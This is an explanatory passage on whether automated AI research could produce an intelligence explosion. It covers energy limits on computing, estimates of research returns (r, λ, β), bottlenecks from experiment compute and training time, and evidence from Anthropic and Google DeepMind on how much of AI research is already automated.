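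Forethought estimates how many bits a calculation erases by considering a chip that combines two 8-bit numbers into one. The chip takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Chips now manage about 10^13, so their energy efficiency could improve roughly three-million-fold, or about six and a half orders of magnitude.

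Landauer's limit is a hard ceiling on the energy efficiency of erasing information, but a reversible computer could avoid it by keeping enough information at each step to run the calculation backwards. Engineers would still have to build one fast and reliable enough to be useful. For current chips, Forethought uses Epoch AI's estimate, based on the design of today's transistors, that energy efficiency could improve 200-fold.

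The figure for chip production is mostly an estimate of available energy. AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply another 3,000-fold, so AI's energy use could grow 300,000-fold in total. If the world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, AI would then use around 6 × 10^22 joules a year. Epoch AI gets a similar figure, 5 × 10^22 joules, by assuming that computers could use energy equal to 1% of the heat the Earth gives off. The practical limits may be much lower, because someone would also have to pay for the solar panels and chip factories, build them and get permission to use the land.

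### Estimates of r

The best recent estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates after full automation. But the 90% credible intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes an r below 1.

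Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress would then accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so growth is proportional to A^0.39:

1. Each doubling of software quality makes growth 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.
2. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.
3. The efficiency of training software currently doubles about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the whole process takes about 17 months.

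A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The speed of this acceleration depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.4 means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times the growth, but economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Data on past progress determine the ratio of λ to β more precisely than either number alone. *GATE* cites an estimate of about 0.4 for λ in the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good data. If r is still 1.39 but λ is 0.4, growth becomes proportional to A^0.11. A tenfold acceleration then takes four and a half years and requires software to become nearly a billion times better.

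An improvement that large is possible under Forethought's ceiling but not under the default ceiling of 10^4 in Epoch AI's model. Even with λ at 1.4, growth with Epoch AI's ceiling term never exceeds 3.7 times its starting rate. A forecast of tenfold acceleration therefore depends on both headroom and r.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong. AI companies were rapidly adding computing power during the period the data cover, so some gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains when companies train it with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones otherwise. This would make the estimate of r too high for a company whose stock of chips is fixed.

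Other problems would make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but a brilliant researcher may be able to do what no number of mediocre ones can. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in a field, which could bias their estimates of r in either direction.

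All these estimates also come from periods when human researchers did the work and their numbers grew at ordinary rates. Nobody has tested the equation on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years.

### Computing power for experiments

A common objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. Suppose a test of a new training method is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing power as the largest training run. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can then run at most 100 tests in the time the largest run takes. Better software doesn't raise that number, because it makes the tests and the training run equally more efficient.

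If progress depends only on the number of tests, S stays constant however many AI researchers the laboratory has, and growth is proportional to A^(−β). With β at 0.7, a thousandfold improvement in software then makes progress 126 times slower, whereas it made progress eight times faster in the model without this constraint.

Chan and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. It isn't clear that experiments have to grow this way. AI researchers already use small experiments to predict how larger systems will perform, and more research might improve those predictions. AI systems that proposed better experiments would also learn more from the same number of chips. But a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and the evidence so far doesn't show how often that happens.

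Training takes time as well as chips. The longest runs now last three months or more. If software progress became ten times as fast, software would double in quality every two weeks. It would double more than six times during one of these runs, so the finished model would already be out of date. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient software could shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much time this would save.

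Data may be another bottleneck, especially in fields such as biology, where a computer can't check an AI system's practice answers as it can in mathematics.

### Evidence from AI laboratories

AI systems already do a large share of the work at the companies that build them. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

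Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If programming takes up a fifth of a researcher's time, an AI system that does all of it instantly makes the researcher only 25% faster. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) concludes that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI systems were automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

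The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. This definition includes many kinds of help that fall short of AI systems doing research on their own.

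His remark and the October report can both be true. If research productivity falls by 20% because ideas become harder to find, while AI raises research effort by 25%, progress continues at the same pace. AI would then be a major factor in progress without accelerating it, and progress would slow if the company stopped using it. The laboratory might also have sped up between the two statements, or it might be releasing models more often without improving them faster. The formal assessment is better evidence on acceleration, since an executive can call something a major factor without measuring it.

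A steady pace of progress at a partly automated laboratory is weak evidence about r, because r describes what happens once AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. If a laboratory doubled its number of AI researchers while its staff and computing power for experiments stayed the same, a clear rise in the pace of progress would show that experiments were not yet the main constraint. If the pace barely changed, the laboratory would probably gain more from chips for experiments than from more AI researchers.
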